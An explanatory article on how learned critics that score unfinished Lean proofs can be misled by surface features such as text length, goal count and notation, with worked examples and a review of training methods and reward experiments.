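# Surface features of the tactic state that mislead learned proof-progress critics

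## What does a proof-progress critic see, and what should it predict?

A proof-progress critic is a machine-learning model that takes the state of an unfinished formal proof and estimates how close the proof is to completion. Another model, the prover, proposes the proof steps. The search produces many partial proofs, most of them dead ends, and the critic's estimates help decide which one to continue. Some researchers also hope to use the estimates as a reward in training. But the critic's input is text, and properties of that text, such as its length or choice of symbols, can change without changing how hard the mathematics is. A critic whose score depends on those properties will sometimes give the wrong partial proof the higher score.

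### Lean and the tactic state

Lean is a proof assistant: a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, together with software that checks the proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that two positive real numbers with sum 1 have a product of at most 1/4. At the start of the proof, Lean prints this:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
h : x + y = 1
⊢ x * y ≤ 1 / 4
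```

This printout is the *tactic state*. The statement after the symbol ⊢ (the turnstile) is the *goal*, which still needs a proof. The lines above it are the *hypotheses*, the named variables and facts that the proof may use. Their names are arbitrary, so `h` could be renamed `sum_eq_one`. A state can hold several goals, each with its own hypotheses. According to *Reading Proof States* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean prints them in order, with the main goal first. The textbook chapter *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* uses "goal" for the hypotheses and the statement together and calls the statement the conclusion, while the glossary in Imperial College London's *Close a goal* uses "goal" for the statement alone. The narrower sense is more convenient when the hypotheses and the goal change separately.

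On paper the proof is short. Since x + y = 1, y equals 1 − x, and the claim becomes x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4. Multiplying by 4 and moving everything to one side gives 4x² − 4x + 1 ≥ 0. The left-hand side is (2x − 1)², and a square is never negative. In Lean the same argument takes three *tactics*, commands that turn one tactic state into another or close a goal:

```
have hy' : y = 1 - x := by linarith
rw [hy']
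nlinarith [sq_nonneg (2 * x - 1)]
```

The first tactic adds the fact y = 1 − x to the hypotheses, with a routine for linear arithmetic supplying its proof. The second replaces y by 1 − x in the goal. The third closes the goal with a routine for nonlinear inequalities, which receives the decisive square as a hint. Just before that last tactic, Lean prints:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
h : x + y = 1
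hy' : y = 1 - x
⊢ x * (1 - x) ≤ 1 / 4
```

The text has grown from 55 characters to 76, not counting line breaks, and only one tactic remains. The proof never uses `hx` or `hy`, because the inequality holds for all real numbers with sum 1. It does need `h`, because x = y = 1 satisfies the other two hypotheses but gives a product of 1.

### Why Lean cannot grade an unfinished proof

Lean's tactics build a *proof term*, a formal object that encodes the whole argument. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for step-by-step proof search, describes the start of a proof as a hole in this term. Each open goal is a hole, and a tactic fills it with something that may contain new holes. When no holes remain, the kernel, a small trusted program, checks the finished term. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in a tactic can therefore cause nothing worse than a confusing error message,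 because the kernel would reject a wrong proof.

For an unfinished proof, the guarantee is only that the theorem follows if every remaining goal is proved. The tutorial part of *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) notes that a tactic may create new goals but that every goal must eventually be closed. Lean does not ensure that this is possible. For instance, it accepts the tactic `clear h`, which deletes the hypothesis `h` from the example, even though the resulting statement is false.

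A failed proof attempt doesn't settle much either. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system that uses Lean to evaluate proofs in ordinary mathematical language, treats a failure or a timeout as inconclusive. No program can compute the exact distance to a proof for every state, because it would then also decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible for a logic as expressive as Lean's. So the sense of progress that *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found missing from Lean has to come from an estimate.

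### What goes in and what comes out

For LeanProgress, a simple critic, George and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to read the printed tactic state and predict the steps remaining as a whole number. On 8,820 test states, the model was exactly right 62.5% of the time and off by 5.1 steps on average. A version that also read the tactics applied so far was right 75.8% of the time, with an average error of 3.2 steps.

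That improvement is a little odd, because the remaining work depends on the state, not on the earlier tactics that led to it. George and colleagues think those tactics reveal the proof's strategy. If so, the model was partly predicting how one particular proof would continue, and the printed state alone did not contain enough information for that.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, uses one network to suggest tactics and act as the critic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that reads the tactic state and returns a list of promising tactics and a value, which estimates how hard the rest of the proof is. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model, with no further training, to estimate the probability that a proof can be completed from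 a given state in a few steps. It records each state as the theorem, the tactics Lean has accepted, the goal as Lean prints it and the attempts that have already failed there.

The same tactic state can print long or short, depending on the settings of Lean's printer. By default, the printer abbreviates most proofs inside expressions, starts to hide terms at a nesting depth of 50 and stops after visiting 5,000 expressions. The Lean Language Reference lists settings that change each of these limits. In *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) trained a prover on printed states and also recorded fully explicit versions of the same terms. The explicit versions contain large amounts of type information that Lean normally infers and leaves out, so a critic trained on the ordinary printout does not receive it.

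Whatever number a critic predicts, a search mostly uses it for ranking. The prediction helps as a correction to the prover's own confidence but is a poor guide alone. George and colleagues converted the predicted number of steps into a score and mixed it with the prover's confidence in the tactics that led to each state. With a weight of 0.2 on the critic, the search proved 45.2% of a test set from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 41.4% without the critic. With all the weight on the critic, it proved 18.5%.

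### Two meanings of progress

"Close to completion" can mean that a short proof of the remaining goals exists. For a tactic state s, the distance d(s) is the length of the shortest sequence of tactics that leads from s to ∅, the state with no goals left. It is infinite if no such sequence exists. This distance depends on the mathematics and on Lean, not on the prover.

It can also mean that a given prover is likely to finish. Let p(s) be the probability that this prover reaches ∅ from s within a fixed budget of time, money or attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability p = 1 − (1 − q)^N. A prover that succeeds on 1% of attempts finishes about 10% of the time in 10 attempts and about 63% of the time in 100. So p for the same state depends on the budget, and it also changes whenever the prover gets more training.

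The value of d depends on what counts as one step. Han and colleagues point out that a single step can finish any proof by supplying the entire proof term. If tactics are unrestricted, every provable goal is therefore one step from the end. A useful distance has to limit the tactics or count something finer, such as the symbols in the proof. In *LEVER*, a search method that can optimise for short proofs, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) count Lean tokens, the small units into which software splits program text. They warn that this measure is also easy to game, because one call to `nlinarith` makes a short proof but conveys nothing about the mathematics behind it.

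Working critics tend to estimate something between the two meanings. LeanProgress trains on the number of steps left in the shortest proof that one prover's search found. This is an upper bound on d, and a loose one if the prover is weak. AlphaProof's value estimates the agent's expected return, with one point subtracted per tactic, so it also depends on the agent. When there are separate goals, it counts only the longest branch, so two independent goals that need two and five tactics count as five, not the seven in the whole remaining sequence. The VERITAS critic estimates a probability, but of finishing "in a few steps".

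The difference matters because d and p can disagree. In the running example, the state before the last tactic has distance 1, but a prover that never tries the square (2x − 1)² may fail there every time, while almost always finishing some ten-step calculation elsewhere. Jain and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this from provers. On 20 university competition problems, a search that heavily weighted brevity produced proofs 21% shorter than a baseline agent's, for $2.59 per problem. Letting the baseline agent find any proof and then shortening it gave a 31% reduction for $1.83. So shorter proofs existed, but aiming for them from the start cost more than shortening a finished proof. With only 20 problems, this result is merely suggestive, but it fits the design of LEVER, which makes separate estimates of the cost of finishing each goal and the length of its remaining proof.

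*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper evidence, also on provers. It rewrites theorem statements into equivalent ones, for instance by reordering arguments or changing notation, and measures how often language-model provers succeed. Some theorems went from almost always being solved to almost never being solved. This was a drop in p, since d can hardly have changed. If k tactics lead from one statement to the other and k tactics lead back, then a proof of either one gives a proof of the other with at most k extra steps, so the two distances differ by at most k, which is small for a simple rewrite.

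Whether a critic should predict p or d depends on its job. For a search with a fixed budget, it should predict p, because a short proof is useless if the prover will never find it. But p is an awkward standard for judging the critic. If a prover does worse after the variables are renamed, a critic that lowers its score is right about that prover, even though the mathematics is the same. The distance d is a steadier reference for whether an edit has brought a proof nearer. An evaluation that uses p has to name the prover and the budget.

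### Appearance and edits

A *surface feature* is a property of the printed state that a program can compute without understanding the mathematics. Some systems build such features into their search scores by hand. *IneqAgent* (2026), a prover for inequalities, combines a language model's score with a second score, weighted at one half, that is based on Lean's checking results and features of the proof text. One such feature is the number of `sorry` markers, Lean's placeholders for missing proofs, which can differ from the number of open goals. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which proves properties of computer programs, scores a split of a goal into lemmas by comparing a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' operator counts with the original goal's count. Splitting a goal with 12 operators into lemmas with at most 6 each scores a little under one half. To guard this score, the system requires that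 the lemmas together prove the goal and that an automatic search finds no counterexample to any of them.

A learned critic has no such explicit formula, but it can count surface features without having been told to. *Over-reliance* is a change in the critic's score that follows a surface feature when the real distance to a proof, d, has not changed in the direction the score implies. For example, a critic over-relies on length if shortening a state's text improves the score while d stays the same or grows. A preference for short states is not over-reliance by itself, since a state can be short because most of the proof is done.

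Testing for it requires edits whose effect on the mathematics is known, and there are two kinds. A *reversible edit* can be undone from the new state, so it loses no information. Examples are renaming x to a and replacing the goal x * y ≤ 1 / 4 with 4 * (x * y) ≤ 1. An *information-losing edit* cannot be undone from the new state. Olejniczak and colleagues give the example of a tactic that turns x > 1 into x > 0, which does not imply x > 1. Deleting `h` from the running example loses information that the proof needs. Deleting `hx` also loses information, since x + y = 1 does not imply that x is positive, but this proof does not need that fact.

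No one appears to have published an experiment that makes such edits to Lean states and measures how a progress critic's score changes. The closest evidence comes from provers, as in the rewriting experiments above, and from reward models that grade mathematics written in ordinary language. Both kinds of model do a different task from a critic, so their weaknesses suggest what to test in critics but don't show that critics share them.

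Four surface features are natural candidates for such tests. The running example has a value for each, and a small edit changes it:

| Surface feature | In the opening state | An edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of open goals | 1 | Make y = 1 − x a separate goal to prove first |
| Length of the printed text | 55 characters, without line breaks | Write 1 / 4 as 25 / 100 |
| Number of hypotheses | 5, counting x and y | Delete `hx`, or add a second copy of `h` |
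| Familiar notation | x and y for real numbers, `h` for a hypothesis | Rename x and y to `q7` and `foo` |

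## Why would a critic learn to judge by appearance?

A critic learns to judge progress from finished proofs, written by people or found by search. In many of these, the text of the state probably gets shorter towards the end, because less remains to be proved. If so, the critic can partly predict its training labels from the length of that text, without working out what is left to prove.

*GamePad* (2018), a learning environment for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, provides an early test of whether surface features carry such a signal. One of its tasks is to classify proof states, as a critic would, as close to the end (fewer than about 5 steps left), far from it (about 20 or more) or in between. The states come from a human-written formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups. Always guessing the most common class was right 53.7% of the time. A simple classifier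 given only a few measurements, including goal size and the number of hypotheses, was right 57.4% of the time. Neural networks that read the full statements reached 65% to 68%.

The measurements improved on guessing a little, by about a quarter as much as the best network did. This doesn't show what the networks relied on, since they could have picked up the same measurements from the text along with much else.

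### Labels that count the remaining steps

To train LeanProgress, George and colleagues took theorems from Mathlib and from Lean Workbook Plus, a large set of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. For each theorem, the existing prover ReProver suggested tactics, and a search tried the most promising ones first. When the search found several proofs, they kept only the one with the fewest tactics. They then labelled each state in that proof with the number of tactics remaining. If the search had found the three-tactic proof in the running example and nothing shorter, the opening state would be labelled 3, the next two states 2 and 1, and the finished state 0.

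Most of the proofs were very short, and the average was 2.47 steps. On such data a model can do quite well by always answering 1 or 2. George and colleagues therefore kept only 1% of the data from proofs of 1 to 5 steps, 30% from proofs of 6 to 10, 50% from 11 to 15, 70% from 16 to 20, and all of the data from longer proofs, which raised the average to 10.1 steps.

This rebalancing makes a constant answer much less effective, but it does little to stop a critic from judging by appearance. Within each proof, the label still falls by one with every tactic, so if the text tends to shrink as the proof proceeds, short text still predicts a small number. The rebalancing may even add a cue. A proof of more than twenty steps is now a hundred times as likely to stay in the data as a proof of five, so anything typical of theorems with very long proofs, including their notation, can help predict a large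 number.

Including earlier tactics made wrong answers less frequent but barely reduced their average error. The state-only model gave a wrong number 37.5% of the time, and its mean error over all answers was 5.08 steps. Exact answers contribute no error, so the wrong answers were off by 5.08 / 0.375, or about 13.5 steps, on average. The same division gives about 13 steps for the version with earlier tactics.

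The state-only model also made odd mistakes on short proofs. For proofs of one to five steps, it was wrong 29.5% of the time, by an average of about five steps. An underestimate can be off by that much only if nearly all of a five-step proof remains, so many of these answers must have been overestimates, with the model mistaking some almost finished proofs for long ones.

These results don't show whether the model judges by appearance. A model could score 62.5% by understanding the mathematics or by learning a good set of cues. The gain from earlier tactics is also ambiguous. Those tactics may reveal the proof's strategy, but a model can also count them to estimate how far along the proof is. George and colleagues don't report a baseline like GamePad's, which predicts the label from text length and goal count alone. Such a baseline would have shown how much of the accuracy those features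 could explain.

### Pairs of states from one successful path

InternLM2.5-StepProver (2024), a Lean prover from InternLM, has a separate critic with 1.8 billion parameters. Its developers added the critic because a search guided only by the prover's confidence seldom reached long proofs. According to its model card, the critic is prompted with the question "Which state is closer to 'no goals'?" and scores the printed text of one state, without counting steps. A finished proof appears as the words "no goals".

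The training data consist of pairs of states, each with a winner. This is also the usual way to train reward models for chatbots, where people choose the better of two answers. In the standard version of the method, a critic that gives scores V(A) and V(B) implies that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(V(B) − V(A))),

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners more probable. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the critic never has to learn what "three tactics left" means.

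Some of the pairs are *path pairs*, which contain two states from the same successful path. The later state always wins. Suppose a successful path has five states with text lengths of 120, 150, 90, 60 and 0 characters, counting the finished state as empty. The rule "shorter wins" gets nine of the ten possible pairs right. It fails only on the first two states, where the text grew.

Four of those nine successes involve the finished state, which is the closest to the end, so they are not evidence of a bad habit. The rule still gets five of the six pairs of unfinished states right. The share of pairs that include the finished state depends on the length of the proof. A proof with k tactics has k + 1 states and k(k + 1)/2 pairs, of which k include the finished state, a share of 2/(k + 1). This is all the pairs in a one-tactic proof, two thirds in a two-tactic proof and 40% in this one. Short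 proofs therefore make "shorter wins" look good almost regardless of how the text changes in the intermediate states.

The training objective rewards the rule as well. Suppose a critic's score is minus the text length divided by 30. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the recorded winner, and its average over the ten pairs is about 0.24. A critic that scores all states alike has a loss of 0.69, so length alone removes about 65% of it. But more than half of the remaining loss comes from the one pair that the critic puts in the wrong order. Training therefore keeps pushing the critic to learn which features made the 150-character state better. It might learn some mathematics this way, or another surface cue, such as that a new hypothesis is a good sign.

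Different rules work on other paths. In the running example, the text grows from 55 characters to 70 when the first tactic adds y = 1 − x, then to 76 when the second rewrites the goal, and then the proof is finished. The rule "shorter wins" orders three of the six pairs correctly, no better than chance, while "longer wins, unless the proof is finished" orders all six correctly. A training set full of such proofs would encourage a critic to prefer long states.

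These calculations show that training can reward a critic for learning a shortcut, but not whether InternLM's critic, or any other, has learned one.

### Pairs of siblings

InternLM's developers also used *sibling pairs*. When a search tries several tactics in the same state, the resulting states are siblings. Each pair ranks the state on the successful path above a sibling that is not on it. Both states are the same number of tactics from the start, so a critic can't rank them correctly just by recognising that one comes from later in a proof.

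Whether a sibling pair penalises "shorter wins" depends on what the other tactic did. In the running example, the successful first tactic leads to a state with 70 characters and two tactics left. The search might also have tried these:

| Other tactic in the opening state | Text length | Tactics left in the same proof | Verdict of "shorter wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `h` | 42 | No proof exists | Wrong |
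| Delete `hx` | 45 | 3 | Wrong |
| Split into the cases x ≤ y and y ≤ x | About 150 | Up to 6 | Right |
| Add x = 1 − y in place of y = 1 − x | 70 | 2 | Tie |

Deleting `h` shortens the state but makes the goal unprovable, so it should teach a critic to distrust short text. Deleting `hx` is harmless but brings the proof no nearer, so that pair also counts against the rule that shorter states are better. The case split supports the rule because it lengthens the state and leaves the same work to do twice, so the critic can reject it by length alone.

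The balance between these kinds of pair depends on the prover, which proposes the tactics. If its failed tactics mostly produce bulky states, sibling pairs strengthen the shortcut that path pairs encourage. They weaken it only if the prover often shortens a state and then gets stuck. If the prover rarely deletes a hypothesis, the critic will have few chances to learn that deleting one can ruin a proof.

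### The dead ends that training leaves out

LeanProgress has no siblings in its training data. Every state comes from a path that ended in a proof, as does every state in a path pair. Because of this selection effect, the critic learns what short states are like only when the proof succeeds, but must score short states in a search where most attempts fail.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 states with very short text. Of these, 100 lie on successful paths, two tactics from the end on average, and the other 900 are dead ends. A critic trained only on successful paths is trained on just those 100, so it learns to predict that about two tactics remain whenever the text is very short. In a similar search, it will give that encouraging estimate to nine dead ends for every state worth pursuing.

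LeanProgress can't give the right answer for a dead end, because the distance to a finished proof is infinite and all the labels are finite. Its test set can't reveal this problem, because the test states also lie on successful paths. George and colleagues kept all states from the same theorem on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents leakage but doesn't add dead ends. High test accuracy is therefore little evidence of how the predictor handles dead ends. Its errors on them may be one reason why a search that followed the predictor alone did so badly.

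A toy problem in *GamePad* contains a small example of a misleading state. It uses an operation ⊕ with two special elements: e disappears when it is on the left, so e ⊕ b = b, and m disappears when it is on the right, so b ⊕ m = b. The goal is b ⊕ (e ⊕ m) = b. Removing e leaves b ⊕ m = b, and one more step finishes the proof. Removing m leaves b ⊕ e = b, which is just as short, but neither rule can simplify it. Finishing the proof from there means putting m back, removing e, and then removing m. This state is therefore three steps from the end, although the longer goal at the start was only two steps away.

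The procedure that generated GamePad's training proofs for this problem never makes the wrong move, so a model trained on them gets no examples of it. GamePad used the proofs to train a model that suggests tactics, so the example illustrates a gap in the data but isn't evidence about critics. Such a gap arises easily, because a set of only correct proofs leaves out the states that look like progress but lead away from the goal.

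The obvious remedy is to train critics on failures too, and some are trained this way. The value function in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) learned to predict whether a goal that came up during a search was eventually resolved. *QEDCartographer* (2024), a system for Coq, uses some states as negative examples, with a target value of 0. These critics can learn that a tidy state may not lead to a proof.

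It is often unclear which states are failures. *CARTS* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier systems often counted every tactic off the known proof path as a mistake, because checking each one is hard. Some of those tactics are good. In the last row of the table, for example, adding x = 1 − y is by symmetry as good a start as adding y = 1 − x, yet a sibling pair records it as the loser. Yang and colleagues also found that negative examples can far outnumber positive ones, which makes training on plain success-or-failure labels unreliable.

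Yang and colleagues' own method trains on sibling pairs, but first discards any pair whose two resulting states are too similar when converted to vectors by a general-purpose text encoder. This filter would probably remove the unfair comparison between x = 1 − y and y = 1 − x. But it might also remove the comparison between b ⊕ m = b and b ⊕ e = b, which differ by one character and are one step and three steps from the end of the proof, respectively. Pairs like that are among the few that a critic can't rank correctly from length or goal count. If the encoder treats them as near-duplicates, the filter removes some of the best training examples along with the false labels. Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

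Their results don't show how much the cleaner data helped. They added the new value function to a standard tree search with three provers and tested it on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The share of problems proved rose from 36.5% to 36.9% and from 39.3% to 40.6% with two of the provers, and fell from 46.7% to 46.3% with the third. The value function also included a correction for how many of the prover's suggestions Lean accepted, so even these small changes were not due to the training pairs alone.

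### Learning from whole failed attempts

A more recent design includes failures systematically. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) train a value function for a prover that writes complete Lean proofs and then repairs them. The value function takes a whole failed proof as input, with Lean's error messages inserted at the lines where they occurred, rather than a tactic state. It helps a search decide whether to repair an earlier attempt or start again from the bare problem.

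The training pairs follow two rules. On a chain of repairs that ends in a correct proof, each attempt ranks above the earlier ones and above the bare problem. The bare problem ranks above every attempt outside the successful chains. A chain with two failed attempts and then a correct proof yields six pairs, including three with the bare problem, and each attempt outside a successful chain adds one more. Because the value function gives each input a single number, it has to score attempts on successful chains above the bare problem and all other attempts below it.

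Text length alone can't satisfy both rules. A bare problem is much shorter than a failed attempt. On miniF2F, the input to the larger of the two provers that Li and colleagues tested averaged 271 tokens when it always started afresh, and about 2,800 when the search mixed fresh starts with repairs. Preferring the shorter text therefore correctly ranks the bare problem above stray attempts, but wrongly ranks it above attempts on a successful chain. Preferring the longer text has the opposite problem. To satisfy both rules, the value function must distinguish promising failed attempts from hopeless ones.

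Li and colleagues also repeat the training. After each round, they use the current value function to guide a new search and add the resulting pairs to the data. If the value function overrates some kind of attempt, the search will select that kind more often, and those that don't lead to a proof will be added as losing examples. A critic trained once on a fixed set of successful proofs doesn't get this correction. The labels are still imperfect, because an attempt counts as hopeless even if one more repair would have led to a proof. The value function improved the search modestly. With 256 attempts per problem, the larger prover solved 110 of 660 university competition problems when it used the value function to choose what to repair, and 104 when it chose at random.

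Whole proof attempts have an additional surface feature, the type of error message. On the harder miniF2F problems, the larger prover repaired about 4% of the errors in which Lean reported that it "failed to synthesize" something, but only 0.07% of those in which the linear-arithmetic routine `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. A value function could learn to prefer attempts with the first message without understanding either proof. That preference might even help a search with a fixed budget, because the message is some evidence of whether this prover is likely to finish.

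## Does the number of open goals track progress?

The number of open goals is easy to read off a tactic state, but it is an unreliable measure of progress. Although zero means the proof is finished, a lower count above zero does not always mean that less work remains. The count gives every goal the same weight, whether it needs one tactic or fifty, and a prover often has to raise the count to make progress.

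### Adding up the remaining work

A proof is complete only when every goal is closed, so closing three out of four does not guarantee that the proof can be finished. *NanoProof* (2026), a Lean prover, therefore searches a tree with two kinds of node. At an OR node, the prover picks one of several tactics, and at an AND node, it has to prove every goal the tactic leaves open.

If the goals are independent, the work left in a state is the sum of the work left in each goal. QEDCartographer's critic uses this directly. It gives each goal s a value V(s) between 0 and 1, which should equal γ^steps(s), where steps(s) is the number of tactics the goal still needs and γ is a constant below 1. A logarithm to base γ turns the value back into a number of tactics, so the estimate for a whole state P is

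steps(P) = Σ log_γ V(s), summed over the goals s in P.

*QEDCartographer* gives the example of a proof by induction that n + 0 = n, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A goal's value is γ raised to the number of steps left to prove it. Induction leaves two goals, a base case with a value of 0.9 (one step) and an inductive case with a value of 0.59 (five steps), so the state is six steps from the end. Multiplying the two values gives the same answer, since 0.9 × 0.59 is about 0.53, or 0.9^6. A state with a single goal of value 0.35 would be ten steps from the end, which is further away even though it has fewer goals.

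The product also handles a hopeless goal correctly, because one goal with a value of 0 gives the whole state a value of 0, however easy the other goals are. A hopeless goal adds one to a count, the same as any other goal.

The number of open goals is more relevant to a critic that predicts p, the chance that a given prover finishes, because each additional goal is another chance to fail. If the prover has an independent 90% chance of closing each of ten goals, it closes all ten only 35% of the time. But it is even less likely to finish when it has a single goal that it closes 20% of the time.

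### When one goal becomes two

Suppose the theorem in the running example also claims that the product is positive:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
h : x + y = 1
⊢ x * y ≤ 1 / 4 ∧ 0 < x * y
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The tactic `constructor` splits this goal into two, which Lean labels `left` and `right`, each with its own copy of the hypotheses. The left goal is the original inequality, which takes three tactics to prove. The right goal takes one, `exact mul_pos hx hy`, which cites the theorem that a product of positive numbers is positive. The whole proof has five tactics, and four remain after the split. With γ = 0.9, an accurate critic of QEDCartographer's kind would raise its value from 0.59 to 0.66, while a critic that only counted goals would lower its score.

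Other steps change the count and the remaining work in other combinations:

| Step | Open goals | Tactics left in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Split the conjunction | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4 |
| Then prove the `right` goal | 2 → 1 | 4 → 3 |
| Add y = 1 − x to the original example | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Split the original example into x ≤ y and y ≤ x | 1 → 2 | 3 → up to 6 |

Splitting the conjunction and splitting into cases add the same number of open goals, but the first reduces the remaining work and the second increases it. A rule against case splits, like the one in MPS-Prover, would correctly reject the case split here, but a rule against adding goals would also reject splitting the conjunction.

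Splitting a conjunction too early can also be a mistake, because a fact proved in one goal is not available in the other. If both halves need y = 1 − x, proving it after the split takes two tactics instead of one. The split adds one open goal whenever it happens, so the number of open goals can't show whether it was well timed.

### Goals that depend on each other

The sum is exact only if the goals are independent and the prover works on them one at a time. In Lean, neither condition always holds.

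One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number in between. Applying the transitivity rule gives the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a *metavariable*, a placeholder for a value the prover has yet to choose. The Lean Language Reference shows a similar step that produces three goals, because Lean also lists the unknown number as a goal. A newer version of the reference describes a setting for the `apply` tactic that controls which new placeholders appear in the list, so the number of open goals depends partly on a convention.

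Closing a goal can ruin the proof. Suppose a prover applies transitivity to 2 ≤ 5, which leaves three goals: 2 ≤ ?m, ?m ≤ 5, and the number ?m itself. *Nazrin* (2026), which presents an automatic proof tactic for Lean, notes that supplying an arbitrary number is easy but may make the other goals impossible. If the prover chooses 7, the count falls from three to two, but one of the remaining goals is 7 ≤ 5. If it instead proves 2 ≤ ?m by citing 2 ≤ 2, Lean infers that ?m is 2. The count then falls from three to one, but the remaining goal is the original 2 ≤ 5, so the two tactics have made no progress.

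Even for independent goals, the sum of the separate distances is only an upper bound on d for the whole state, because one command can act on several goals. The Language Reference's chapter on the Lean tactic language gives an example in which x is either 1 or 2 and the goal is x < 3. Splitting into the two cases leaves two goals. Each can be closed with its own call to Lean's simplifier, but a single command can also run the simplifier on both.

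### How a low count can hide work

Leaving a conjunction unsplit is the simplest way to keep the goal count low, and it takes no special tactic. An unsplit conjunction of two claims, or of ten, counts as one goal, even though the split and the proof of every claim remain to be done. A search that ranks states by goal count will therefore put the unsplit state ahead of the split one and spend its time trying other tactics there, although splitting was the right move.

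A prover can also replace a goal with a stronger statement. Lean's tactic reference describes `suffices`, which replaces the main goal with another statement once the prover has shown that the new one implies the old one. In the original example, the prover could replace x * y ≤ 1 / 4 with x * y ≤ 1 / 4 ∧ 0 < x * y, since the first half of the conjunction is the old goal. There is still one goal, but the proof above now needs five tactics instead of three. This can be sensible, because a combined statement is sometimes easier to prove by induction than its parts. But the stronger statement may be false. For example, x * y ≤ 1 / 8 implies the old goal but is false when x = y = 1/2. Replacing the goal with this statement would produce an unprovable state with the same number of goals and hypotheses, the same length and the same notation as the old one.

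Focusing on one goal hides the others without changing them. Lean users often put the proof of each goal in a bullet or a `case` block, and the Language Reference recommends bullets whenever a tactic produces more than one new goal. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains that Lean hides the other goals inside such a block. If the prover focuses on the `right` goal in the example, the printed state contains only 0 < x * y. One tactic closes it, and the display inside the block then shows no goals left, although the left-hand inequality is still unproved. Lean's final check is unaffected, since the other goals come back when the block ends.

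The same thing can happen in software built for automated search. *Pantograph* (2024) describes an interface between Lean and machine-learning systems. In one of its examples, a prover applies transitivity to 2 ≤ 5 and then works on the goal for the unknown number. When the prover chooses 3, Pantograph treats the resulting state as solved. A separate command, `goal.continue`, then brings back the two inequalities, each of which needs another tactic. Rocq (formerly Coq) also lets users choose which goals to display, according to the proof mode chapter of its manual.

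A critic that receives only the focused goal can't account for the other open goals, however good it is at mathematics. InternLM's critic, which compares states by their closeness to "no goals", could not distinguish a finished proof from a finished block if its input was "no goals" in both cases. Whether this happens depends on the software around the critic, which can avoid the problem by restoring the full list of goals before requesting a score.

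Many systems keep that list themselves and score the goals separately. Earlier work gave the model the entire tactic state, but *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) introduced a search that checks which goals share metavariables and splits the state where it can, to reuse results and work on several goals in parallel. *LeanTree* also separates goals as far as shared metavariables allow. *NanoProof* uses a state with four goals to contrast a critic that scores them all together with one that scores each separately.

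A critic that scores one goal at a time can't over-rely on the number of goals, because its input doesn't include that number. The search has to combine the scores, by a sum, a product or, as in AlphaProof, the longest branch. Scoring goals separately also makes focusing harmless, as long as the search keeps track of the goals it has set aside. It doesn't help with an unsplit conjunction, which is a single goal in both designs, so the critic has to recognise from the statement that two proofs are needed.

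### An experiment with a goal-count reward

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tested the goal count as part of a reward. They started from Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a model that writes whole Lean proofs, and trained it to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. Their main reward depended on whether the proof passed Lean's check, with a smaller reward for correct formatting. In additional experiments, they used Lean's record of the state before and after each tactic to reward particular kinds of successful proof.

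For a tactic that changes the number of open goals from g_before to g_after, the goal-count term is

R_state change = max(0, 1 − g_after / g_before).

Closing the only open goal earns 1, closing one of two earns 0.5, and a tactic that leaves the count unchanged or raises it earns 0. A second term, R_tactic count, is the number of tactics in the proof. A third, R_automation, is the average of hand-assigned scores for how much work each kind of tactic does automatically. The full reward is

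R_final = R_failed, if the proof fails;

R_final = R_success + λ_tc R_tactic count + λ_at R_automation + λ_sc R_state change, if it succeeds.

The three λ values set the weights. Ji and colleagues tried each term with a weight of 1.0 and tested the resulting provers on miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Reward used in training | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 63.1% |
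| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With the goal-count term | 67.2% |
| With the tactic-count term | 69.2% |
| With the automation term | 68.0% |

The prover trained with the goal-count term scored lowest among the trained provers, but the differences are small. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so the gap between 68.4% and 67.2% is three problems. Ji and colleagues report one figure for each reward, with no repeated training runs. For a different prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, they list a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points at 32 attempts. If each result here varied by the same amount, the difference between two results would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. Variation between training runs would add uncertainty.

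An obvious weakness of the formula is that it gives no credit to tactics that only prepare a goal to be closed. In the five-tactic proof of the conjunction, if the line that adds y = 1 − x counts as one tactic, the split, the added equation and the substitution each earn 0, closing the left goal earns 0.5, and closing the right one earns 1.

Ji and colleagues don't say how they combined these values into one number for the proof. The sum is 1.5 and the average is 0.3. A proof that gave the entire argument in one tactic would score 1 either way, which is lower than the five-tactic proof's sum but much higher than its average. Formatting might also affect the score. If Lean's record shows only the focused goal inside a bullet, each closing tactic takes the count from one to zero and earns 1. Adding bullets would then raise the sum from 1.5 to 2, not counting any reward for the bullets themselves,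 without changing the mathematics.

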